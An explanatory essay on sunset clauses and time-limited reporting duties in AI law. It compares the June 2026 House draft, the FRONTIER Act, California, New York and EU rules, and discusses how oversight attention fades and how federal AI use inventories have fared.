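# Time-limited AI oversight and what happens when reporting requirements lapse

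## What it means for oversight to expire

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a federal AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to a federal agency and undergo outside audits twice a year. Those duties would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress voted to keep them.

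Such a provision is called a sunset clause. It ends a law, duty or power on a set date unless the legislature acts to keep it. American legislators have used sunset clauses for decades, even on matters as small as barber licensing. They have a new reason to use them for AI, because a rule that fits the technology one year may not fit it the next. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for members of Congress, suggests that AI rules may need some mechanism for periodic review. The drawback of an end date is that oversight can stop just because the date passed, without anyone deciding it was useless.

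The June text was a draft for public comment. The FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from it, followed in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### Who reports what to whom

A reporting mandate is a binding duty to give specified information to a government body, a legislature or the public. Much of what AI companies share with the US government falls outside this definition because it is voluntary. For example, a White House executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which some developers show the government their models before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company can leave such an arrangement at any time, without a law having to expire first.

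Some mandates require companies to report to the public. The 2026 draft would have required a frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. "Frontier developer" is the legal name for a company that trains the most capable AI models, and laws usually define it by the amount of computation used in training. The draft set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as did recent frontier AI legislation in California, New York and Illinois, and added a minimum annual revenue of $50 million.

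Other mandates require companies to report to an agency. The main example in AI law is the duty to report a critical safety incident, the legal term for events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model. The draft gave companies 15 days from discovery to report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's law also allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. Under the draft, these reports would have been confidential, so the public would not have known if they stopped.

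In the last link, an agency reports to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* describes this kind of duty as a legal requirement for an executive branch body to send Congress specific information. In the draft, that body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI systems. Its director would have sent Congress and the president a yearly summary of the incidents, without company names. The summary could contain only what companies had told the center, so if the companies' duty to report ended first, the center could still owe Congress a summary but have no information to put in it.

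The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* explains that reports to Congress help legislators monitor the executive branch, check that it complies with the law and decide what to do next. Published reports by companies also give enforcers specific statements to test. The draft would have made it unlawful for a developer to knowingly give a false account of its catastrophic risks in a published model report, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

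Mandates also differ in timing. Some require reports at regular intervals, some require a single report, and some require a report only if a certain event happens. Incident reports are due only after an incident, so a year without them may mean either that no incidents occurred or that companies stopped filing.

A review mandate requires an official or a body to evaluate whether the rule itself still works, instead of examining the company. Legislators usually create one through a review clause, which requires an evaluation by a set date but leaves the law in force whatever the result. The draft included such a mandate within its larger, expiring scheme. Each year, the center's director would have recommended changes to the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" to keep up with the technology. Congress could have ignored every recommendation and left the old definitions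 in place.

In practice, these devices differ in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The duty ends under a sunset clause but continues under a review clause. Under automatic renewal, the mandate runs for another term unless someone acts to end it. An event trigger starts a review or ends a rule when a specified condition occurs, rather than on a set date. For instance, a legislature might order a review once AI systems reach a stated level of capability.

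### Statutes and executive orders

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and only another statute can change it or end it early. Winning the votes for a statute is difficult, so statutory duties are hard to create, extend or remove. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but the Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside appropriations or defense authorization laws. These start as must-pass bills, which legislators cannot easily let fail and so use to carry other measures. Supporters of reauthorization, a legislature's vote to continue an expiring law with or without changes, have to compete for the same limited space in these bills.

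An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, but it has a narrower reach than a statute, because it can require private companies to report only under authority that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. A later president can cancel it with a signature, so a duty in an order depends heavily on who holds office. Congress can make such a policy more secure by writing it into statute, as it did in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took up the American AI Initiative that President Trump had begun by executive order in 2019.

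### Five ways a duty ends or fades

A mandate lapses when its end date passes without renewal. Nobody has to decide to end it or defend ending it. It can lapse even when most legislators want to keep it, because they may fail to agree on the details or find time for a vote. The risk is familiar from cybersecurity. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm DLA Piper, pointed out that federal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats would expire at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress acted.

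Revocation ends a mandate through a deliberate act. A president can end a predecessor's reporting order by signing a new order that revokes it. This can be as quick as a lapse, but opponents know who is responsible.

When a statute imposes the duty, the legislature revokes it by voting to repeal it. Sometimes the agency that must write the reports suggests repeal, since reports take staff time and the people who asked for them may have lost interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* analyzed a proposal in Congress that would have had agencies submit any such suggestion with the report in question.

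A legislature can postpone a duty before it begins. Statutes often leave time between enactment and the first deadline so that companies and agencies can prepare. The 2026 draft, for example, allowed a year before the first risk framework was due. If the legislature moves the deadline during that time, the duty stays in the law but no reports arrive, and the legislature can postpone the deadline again.

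Oversight can lapse through neglect even when the text of the law doesn't change. Companies may file reports late or not at all, or file reports that nobody reads, and an agency may lack the staff to pursue them. The 2026 draft would have required the center's director to review every incident report a developer submitted. Such a clause helps ensure that reports are read, but does little about those that are never filed.

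Time-limited oversight mainly ends by lapsing, but a duty with no end date may not last either. A president may revoke it, a legislature may repeal or postpone it, or everyone involved may lose interest. Whether a sunset clause weakens oversight depends on how often those things happen to duties without one.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It matters for AI because states began regulating it before Congress did. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The 2026 draft had a narrower clause that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, as well as general laws such as those on civil rights.

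The effect of a federal lapse depends on whether federal law has preempted state reporting duties. If states remain free to legislate, their reporting duties can continue after the federal one ends. But if a federal law displaces the state duties, and its own reporting duty lapses while the preemption clause stays in force, companies would owe reports to neither level of government. The draft avoided this gap by setting the same end date for the reporting duties, the audits and the preemption clause.

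### Where sunset clauses came from

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, traces laws with end dates back to the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798. The idea of putting end dates on government bodies gained support in the twentieth century, out of a worry that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s and later sat on the Supreme Court, urged President Franklin D. Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight at that", but Roosevelt did nothing, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002). In 1972, Congress tried the idea on a small scale when it limited federal advisory committees to two years unless they were formally renewed or a statute set another term.

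The modern movement began in Colorado. The state chapter of Common Cause, a national group that campaigns for accountable government, was frustrated with its attempts to reform the state's regulatory boards and proposed that the boards should expire. Craig Barnes, a Denver lawyer, supplied the word "sunset". (The political scientist Theodore Lowi later wrote, in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, that Common Cause had innocently taken the idea from him and given it a better name.) Governor Richard Lamm signed the bill on April 22, 1976.

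Licata's *Sunset Laws* described how the act worked a year later. The act listed 39 boards and commissions, which regulated trades from barbering to hearing aid sales, and scheduled them all to end over six years. Before an agency's end date, both houses of the legislature had to hold a public hearing at which the agency had to show that the public needed it. The legislature could then pass a bill to continue the agency for up to six years. Otherwise, the agency had one year to close its affairs or keep trying to survive.

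The important change in the Colorado law was that an agency would end unless the legislature passed a bill to continue it. Previously, abolishing an agency had always required a bill, and a bill can fail in committee, on the floor, in the other house, or because the session runs out. Those obstacles had protected agencies, but under the new law they made it harder to keep one.

Colorado still uses the process, but on less strict terms. According to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*, the legislature can now renew an agency for up to 15 years, and if the state's review office recommends renewal, that office must demonstrate the public need.

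Other states copied the law quickly. In *The Status of Sunset in the States*, a report for Common Cause, Stephens (1982) counted 35 states with sunset laws. Ten of these laws covered only regulatory agencies, fifteen added selected other bodies, and ten covered every agency the legislature had created. By then Common Cause was playing down the idea that sunset would shrink government or save large sums. It wanted agencies to perform better and legislators to review them regularly, and Stephens called the number of abolished agencies the wrong measure of success. Common Cause's founding chairman, John Gardner, had insisted in 1976 that competent studies should come before any decision and that safeguards should prevent arbitrary termination. The original design therefore combined the threat of termination with an organized review. McMurtry found that by 2001, 16 of the 45 states that answered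 a survey had repealed or suspended their sunset laws or let them fall inactive.

Congress never adopted a general system, although the Senate voted 87 to 1 in 1978 for a bill that would have put most federal programs through review at least once every ten years. Instead, Congress has attached end dates to particular provisions, including parts of the 2001 Patriot Act. Such a clause can set a deadline without setting up a review to inform the decision on renewal.

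The end dates in the 2026 AI draft come from this second practice, though the reasoning still resembles Colorado's. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justified the expiry of the preemption clause on the ground that it would force Congress to stay engaged. But Colorado's legislators designed expiry dates to end weak agencies, and an agency facing abolition had staff and allies with good reason to defend it at the hearing. A disclosure requirement is less certain to have defenders. The companies that write the reports also pay for them, and if the legislature does nothing, the requirement expires without the companies having to argue against it.

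## How end dates are written into AI laws

The June 2026 draft prepared in the U.S. House of Representatives ran to more than 250 pages. Its part on frontier AI has five short clauses that would have ended the draft's main provisions three years after enactment. Each clause covers something different, which would have mattered once Congress tried to renew the law.

### The five clauses in the June draft

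Three of the clauses are nearly identical. The sections on transparency, audits and preemption of state law would each "cease to have effect" after three years unless Congress reauthorized them first. The reauthorization condition adds little in law, since Congress can always pass a new statute, but it suggests that the drafters expected a vote.

Under a blunter clause, the section establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation "shall terminate" after three years. That section would have let the center hire experts above the normal government pay scale, charge fees and license auditors. The Commerce Department already ran the center without such a statute, so it could probably have kept the office open afterwards, but without those powers. Obernolte was also pursuing a separate bill to write the center into law, which a House committee approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal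 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). With two statutes, the duty to send reports and the agency that receives them could expire at different times.

The remaining clause ends the Commerce Department's power to write regulations under the transparency section, except for minor corrections. Although the whole section expires on the same day, the clause would matter if Congress hurriedly renewed the section by changing only the date in its final sentence. Companies would still owe reports, but the department could no longer update the rules on what those reports must contain.

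One section in the same part of the draft has no end date. It protects employees and contractors from retaliation when they report an "AI violation", which the draft defines as a breach of federal law related to AI. This protection would have outlasted many of the duties whose breach workers could report. In the fourth year, workers could still safely report a violation of federal law, but a company that dropped its published risk framework that year would no longer be breaking federal law by doing so.

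The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft mentions the three-year limit under preemption and nowhere else in the part on frontier AI. The headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had the same emphasis. Anyone relying on either would have wrongly concluded that the duties on companies were permanent and only the limits on states were temporary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worked from the provisions themselves and objected that the draft would build significant governance systems and then unwind them after a relatively short time.

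The draft would have ended its frontier AI provisions after three years, but it set longer periods elsewhere. It would have extended the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats to 2035, ten years past its previous end date, and required state and local workforce boards to consider AI job forecasts for five years. The three-year limit applied to the area where the technology changes fastest and where the government would have had to build the most before oversight could start.

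### How much oversight fits into three years

A three-year law provides less than three years of oversight because its term begins at enactment, while most duties begin later. Each month of preparation shortens the time those duties apply.

Under the draft, only a licensed auditor could perform the audits, and no licensed auditors would have existed on the first day. The Commerce Department would have had 60 days to establish the center and three more months to appoint its director. The director would then have written licensing rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit, and allowed a period for public comment. Each applicant would have submitted a plan describing its tests and methods. Before granting a license, the director would have had to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate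 for every category of catastrophic risk.

The draft set no deadline for the licensing rules, but it required large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million) to retain a licensed auditor within one year of enactment and twice a year after that.

If the center finished on time and the first audits began at month 12, further audits would follow at months 18, 24 and 30. The next would be due at month 36, when the section ends, so the section would produce four rounds of audits in three years.

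Late licensing reduces the number of audit rounds. If the first audit begins in month *m*, the number of rounds is (36 − *m*) ÷ 6, rounded up. A start at month 18 leaves three rounds, and a start at month 24 leaves two. A developer that preferred fewer audits would benefit from any delay in the licensing rules, including delay caused by a lawsuit.

Four audits is a minimum, because the director could have ordered more, such as after a critical safety incident. But the last round would have been weaker than the others. After an audit, a developer had 30 days to send the director a report on the findings, and two more weeks to tell the auditor what it had fixed. If the audit that began at month 30 took longer than five months, the developer's report would have been due after the section expired. It's possible that no one would have checked whether the developer had fixed a deficiency found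 in that round.

Legislators would have faced the shortage even earlier, because a committee that began work on renewal two years after enactment could have read the results of at most two completed rounds.

Other duties would also have started late. The center had 180 days to open a channel for confidential incident reports. Companies would have had to report through that channel, so they might have filed for only two and a half years. Their risk frameworks were due after one year and had to be reviewed at least annually after that. This guaranteed one review while the law was in force, at month 24, because the next was due as the section expired.

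The draft's sunset clauses also ran from enactment, but the center's yearly summary of incidents was due each January 1, starting in 2028. If enacted on December 1, 2026, the law would have ended on December 1, 2029, and Congress would have received two summaries. Enactment two months later would have moved the end to February 2030 and added a third summary.

The draft also tied funding to the calendar, authorizing $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, the last of which ends on September 30, 2029. Under the later enactment date, the center would have run on fees and unspent funds for its last four months. Utah avoided this kind of mismatch by setting a calendar date for the repeal of its AI law, but with a fixed date, a bill that passes late is in force for less time.

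The draft required developers and auditors to keep unredacted audit reports and the supporting material for five years, but the audit section, which contained that duty, would have ceased to have effect after three. The section had no exception for records, so a company could have argued that it was free to discard them just when investigators, or a Congress reconsidering the law, might want them.

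### A bill with no end date

The sponsors dropped the sunset clauses from the version they introduced in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no end date for its reporting duties, audits or preemption of state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also lists none and gives no reason for the change. Anyone who wanted to end the duties would have to get another bill passed, facing all the obstacles that used to protect Colorado's boards.

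The bill changed the draft's duties as well as its end date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would take over the role that the draft gave to the center's director. Companies would report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own framework. Very large ones, with at least $10 billion in such spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also need a licensed organization to assess whether the framework is good enough.

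The licensed assessments would have no fixed start date, which suits a permanent law but would have severely weakened a temporary one. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. The developers' duty begins one year after the first license goes to an organization with room for a client, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. This is an event trigger. The date depends on a license existing, so companies never face a duty they cannot meet. If the first license came a year after enactment, the duty would begin at the end of the second year. Had the sponsors kept the three-year sunset, only one year of assessments would have remained.

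One weakness of an event trigger is that the event may not happen. If no organization qualifies for a license, or the Under Secretary is slow to grant one, very large developers owe no assessment, and there is no fixed date on which the requirement begins anyway. The bill addresses this only through an annual report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report would cover how many licensed organizations exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

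The bill has no sunset, so it relies on scheduled reviews to stay current. The Under Secretary must review the rules for risk frameworks at least once a year. At least every two years, they must also review the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. This goes further than the June draft, in which the director could only recommend new definitions to Congress.

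But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. Raising the computation threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷ would exempt every model in between, so the permanent law could come to cover less over time without any vote. The bill does tie each decision to which models and companies present catastrophic risk, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If better methods produced equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass a law to lower the threshold and cover them.

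The July bill also contains an expiry that would end a company's permission to run its models if it did nothing, whereas a sunset clause would eventually release it from the duty. Starting one year after enactment, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and the people responsible for answering the government's questions. The company would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if a model changed hands or the information changed materially. The penalty for failing to renew would be $10,000 a day.

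None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of early September, it showed no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. HB9925 will die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

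### Emergency powers that run out

The end dates in the FRONTIER Act limit the government's powers, not companies' duties. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes every such order expire because an order could stop a company's most valuable product, and violating the order could cost $10 million per day.

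The secretary begins with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgment that the danger exists. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close to wait. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that moment.

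After receiving a provisional order, the company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days before the provisional order lapses. If the decision comes earlier, the secretary has at most seven days, because the provisional order lapses a week after the decision. If the company doesn't ask for a hearing, the secretary can issue the final order at any time between day 10 and day 45.

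If the department misses this window, it could lose its power over a model that is still dangerous, even if it has solid evidence. The bill bars a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, and a final order requires a provisional one. No other part of government could step in, because the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

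The provisional order could last up to 45 days and the final order up to 90, so a restriction could last at most 135 days without renewal. Keeping it in place for a full year would take three renewals, each requiring a new finding. The secretary would also have to lift an order early once the company met its conditions or the danger had passed.

Like a sunset clause, these time limits put the burden on the side that wants to keep the measure, but the burden is much lighter. The secretary can renew an order alone, without winning a majority in two chambers or finding time on a crowded legislative calendar, and also has the evidence at hand. A lapse is therefore more likely to mean that the secretary no longer saw an imminent danger, though it could also mean that the department missed a deadline.

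The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders and renewals and to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. If an order lapses, the secretary must tell the responsible committees within seven days and explain why. The June draft had no such requirements for its own expiring sections, so no official would have had to tell anyone that the companies' reporting duties had ended.

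### The state laws

Many of the proposed federal requirements came from the states. DLA Piper said the June draft's sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers borrowed heavily from recently enacted laws on frontier AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill's preemption clause is aimed at three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

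Most of the pattern comes from California's law, signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027, that office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions.

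The June federal draft copied nearly all of this, including the yearly recommendations on definitions, but added an end date. California's lawmakers put no sunset clause on the developers' duties and used the Department of Technology's recommendations to keep up with the technology.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report annually. Unlike a disclosure rule alone, the office provides staff whose work depends on receiving developers' reports. New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which the July bill adopted.

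Federal law could override the durations that states set for their AI laws. The June draft's preemption clause would have suspended the state laws for three years, after which states could presumably have enforced them again. The July bill's ban on state rules about frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting has no end date. The bill would replace California's permanent duties with federal ones that are also permanent unless Congress changes them.

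### Review without expiry in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no general end date. It relies instead on review clauses, most of them in Article 112. As adopted, that article requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to check once a year whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether to widen the categories of high-risk use, extend the transparency rules or strengthen supervision. It must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

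The Commission must attach a proposal for amendments if it thinks one is appropriate. If it proposes nothing, or if the European Parliament and the member states' governments can't agree on a change, companies' obligations stay the same. If Congress had passed the June draft in late 2026, its frontier provisions would have expired in late 2029, a few months after the Commission's first full evaluation. Congress would have had to extend the provisions by then to keep them in force, while the EU's rules would have continued without a vote.

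Companies release new AI models every few months, so a full evaluation every four years is slow. The yearly check is more frequent, but it covers only the two lists.

The act also contains an automatic renewal. The Commission may amend certain parts of the act, including the list of high-risk uses, without a new law. Article 97 grants this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews for further five-year periods unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before a period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end of the five-year period. Legislators therefore get a date, a report and an opportunity to stop, as they would under a sunset clause, but the power continues if they do nothing.

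### The clocks compared

The texts differ most in what happens if no one acts, as the last column of the table shows. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act are proposals, while the California and EU texts are enacted law.

| Text | What the clock governs | Period | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Company reports, audits and preemption | 3 years from enactment | All of them end together |
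| June 2026 draft | The center's statutory powers | 3 years from enactment | The powers end, though Commerce could keep the office |
| June 2026 draft | Power to write transparency rules | 3 years from enactment | Rules stay fixed, even if Congress has renewed only the duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Company reports, audits and preemption | No end date | All of them continue |
| FRONTIER Act | Coverage thresholds | Review at least every 2 years | Thresholds stay the same |
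| FRONTIER Act | A developer's disclosure statement | 1 year | The developer may not operate its frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act | Provisional emergency order | Up to 45 days | The restriction ends |
| FRONTIER Act | Final emergency order | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | The restriction ends |
| California SB 53 | Company reports | No end date, with yearly advice on definitions | Duties and definitions continue unchanged |
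| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Evaluation of the act | Yearly for two lists, every 4 years for the whole | The act continues unchanged |
| EU AI Act, Article 97 | The Commission's power to amend parts of the act | 5 years | The power renews itself |

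## How attention fades while a duty is in force

Attention to a reporting duty may fade long before the duty expires. Legislators may stop asking for the reports, and officials may stop following up on late ones. By the time renewal comes up, few people may remember why the duty mattered, even if it has worked well.

### Cycles, patrols and alarms

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs divided the usual course of public concern into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, a problem worries some experts, but the public hardly notices it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the government can fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as people get discouraged or bored and another problem takes over the news. In the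 last stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, although the agencies and programs that began during the alarm usually continue.

Legislators tend to pass reporting laws while the public is alarmed, but the first reports may be a year away, as in the June 2026 draft. If Downs is right, many of the people who demanded the reports will have lost interest by then.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz doubted that a legislature is neglecting oversight just because it appears inactive. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), they compared two kinds of oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through hearings and reports. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain, and steps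 in when they do. They argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because legislators on patrol spend much of their time on conduct that nobody objects to, while responding to complaints lets them help voters who will be grateful.

A lack of hearings on an AI law could mean that nobody has complained. But oversight that relies on complaints works only if outsiders can see the problem. A person whose benefits claim was wrongly refused may not know that the agency used AI, and outsiders are unlikely to notice a dangerous incident inside an AI company. Whistleblower protections give employees a way to report problems. Regular reports allow routine checks, but they do little good unless somebody reads them.

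Studies of congressional hearings support parts of both theories. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) traced hearings and news coverage of subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides over several decades. Attention came in bursts between long quiet periods, as Downs would have expected, but the agencies and rules created during a burst went on shaping policy for years. Joel Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) found that committees held far more oversight hearings in the early 1980s than in the early 1960s. Routine inspection can evidently grow as well as shrink, and committees had gained many staff in the meantime. Neither book gives a standard rate at which attention declines after a crisis.

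### If attention halved every year

How much attention a law still gets when it comes up for renewal depends on how fast that attention fades. If attention halved every year after enactment, one eighth would be left when a three-year law came up for renewal. The halving is an assumption, and the real rate could be faster or slower.

More generally, if attention takes *h* years to halve, the share left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). A new shock, such as a serious accident, adds attention that then fades at the same rate. The table shows how much of the original attention is left for different values of *h*, and how much an equally large shock two years after enactment would add.

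| Time for attention to halve | Left after 2 years | Left after 3 years | Left after 3 years, with a new shock at year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 2% | 27% |
| 1 year | 25% | 13% | 63% |
| 2 years | 50% | 35% | 106% |

If attention halves every year, the shock leaves five times as much attention at renewal as there would be without it. But the same shock six months after enactment would leave only 30 percent at year three. If it came a month after the law expired, supporters would have plenty of attention but would need to pass a new law.

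The model does not include how attention returns as an expiry date approaches. It also treats attention as a single quantity, although some groups have reason to keep watching. Companies pay for compliance every year, so they are likely to follow the law closely after most voters have forgotten it. As general interest falls, legislators may hear mainly from the companies that file the reports.

### What the Mythos announcement changed

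US policy debate went through such a shock in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials considered requiring government approval before models were released, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. In June the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of its new voluntary program for testing models. The administration also used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model.

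The shock affected Congress too. Bullock reports that Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan joined him, and wrote that the news about Mythos had motivated her. Their draft appeared about two months after Mythos was announced. If attention has been falling by half per year since April, about 60 percent of it will remain when this Congress ends in January 2027.

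The change didn't reach everyone whose support a reporting law would need. Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the draft's oversight system, had generally been skeptical about AI safety and had not publicly changed his views. A shock also draws attention to a particular danger. The White House's new testing program concerned cyberattacks, so officials who had become worried about hacking might still have cared little about reports on other risks.

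### Telling the causes apart

Poor reporting doesn't prove that attention has faded, because a lack of staff or badly drafted rules can produce the same result. If fading attention is the cause, reports should start well and then deteriorate while the rules and the workforce stay about the same. A staff shortage is more likely to be the cause when officials clearly want the work done but finish it late. Badly drafted rules usually cause trouble from the start. These causes can overlap, since a legislature that has lost interest may also cut an agency's budget.

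About five months after California's frontier AI law took effect, Bullock observed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had complied by publishing a framework that described its precautions only in general terms. The state had no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors normally gave, because the statute set no minimum standard for the framework's quality. Attention had hardly had time to fade, and more of it wouldn't have helped much, because the problem was in how the law was drafted.

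### Inventories of the government's own AI

The US government has kept one AI reporting duty going for six years. In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list the ways they use AI. Two years later, Congress wrote the inventories into statute through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defense authorization law.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) list of federal AI requirements, gives the statutory duty's term as starting by February 23, 2023, and running "continuously thereafter for 5 years", so it should end in February 2028. After that, the inventories would depend on the 2020 order and a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The executive branch could withdraw both without asking Congress.

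Most of the early inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the fiscal year 2022 lists of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three said they had none. Only five agencies gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was still in planning or already in operation. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

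These faults appeared too early for fading attention to be a good explanation. Part of the problem was a lack of central guidance. A 2020 law required OMB to tell agencies how to acquire and use AI, but OMB had not done so by December 2023, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow its guidance. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had also failed to tell agencies which of them had to carry out certain AI requirements. Of the 23 agencies, 10 met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 met some, and one was exempt.

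Gaps could remain even after a direct request for corrections. GAO recommended that 15 agencies fix their inventories. When the Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory in response, GAO found it still incomplete.

The latest round of inventories, for 2025, was large but late. FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, reported that internal guidance told agencies to send their inventories to OMB by November 4 and publish them by December 2. The first deadline fell during a government shutdown. Agencies began publishing in January 2026, and OMB completed the combined list in April. This delay is weak evidence of fading attention, because a shutdown keeps even interested staff from working.

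Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, including 445 that agencies considered "high-impact". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The report calculated a rise of 105 percent from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70 percent, probably because they used different 2024 totals. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a 2024 total of 2,133 uses across 41 agencies, which would make the rise 69 percent. Some of the growth may reflect more agencies reporting, and a longer list does not prove that individual entries have become more complete since the 2023 audit.

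Still, the inventories survived a change of president that ended much of the previous administration's AI policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order in January 2025, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that OMB kept the inventories and the agencies' chief AI officers, so each agency has someone responsible for its inventory. The inventories were also useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt more AI, because they show how much AI agencies are using. An inventory that mainly exposed failures might have had less support.

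OMB did drop some other protections when it replaced its 2024 memorandum in April 2025. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), the new version kept the inventories, human oversight and the right to appeal, but removed the requirements to notify people about AI and let them opt out. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, this kept the records needed for police-patrol oversight but weakened fire-alarm oversight, because people can still appeal a decision but may not know that AI played a part in it.

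### Ninety-four requirements and little evidence of compliance

The inventories are one of federal agencies' many AI duties. GAO counted 94 requirements in force in July 2025 that applied across the government or had government-wide effects. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. The count excludes more than 100 requirements from Biden's executive order, which had been revoked.

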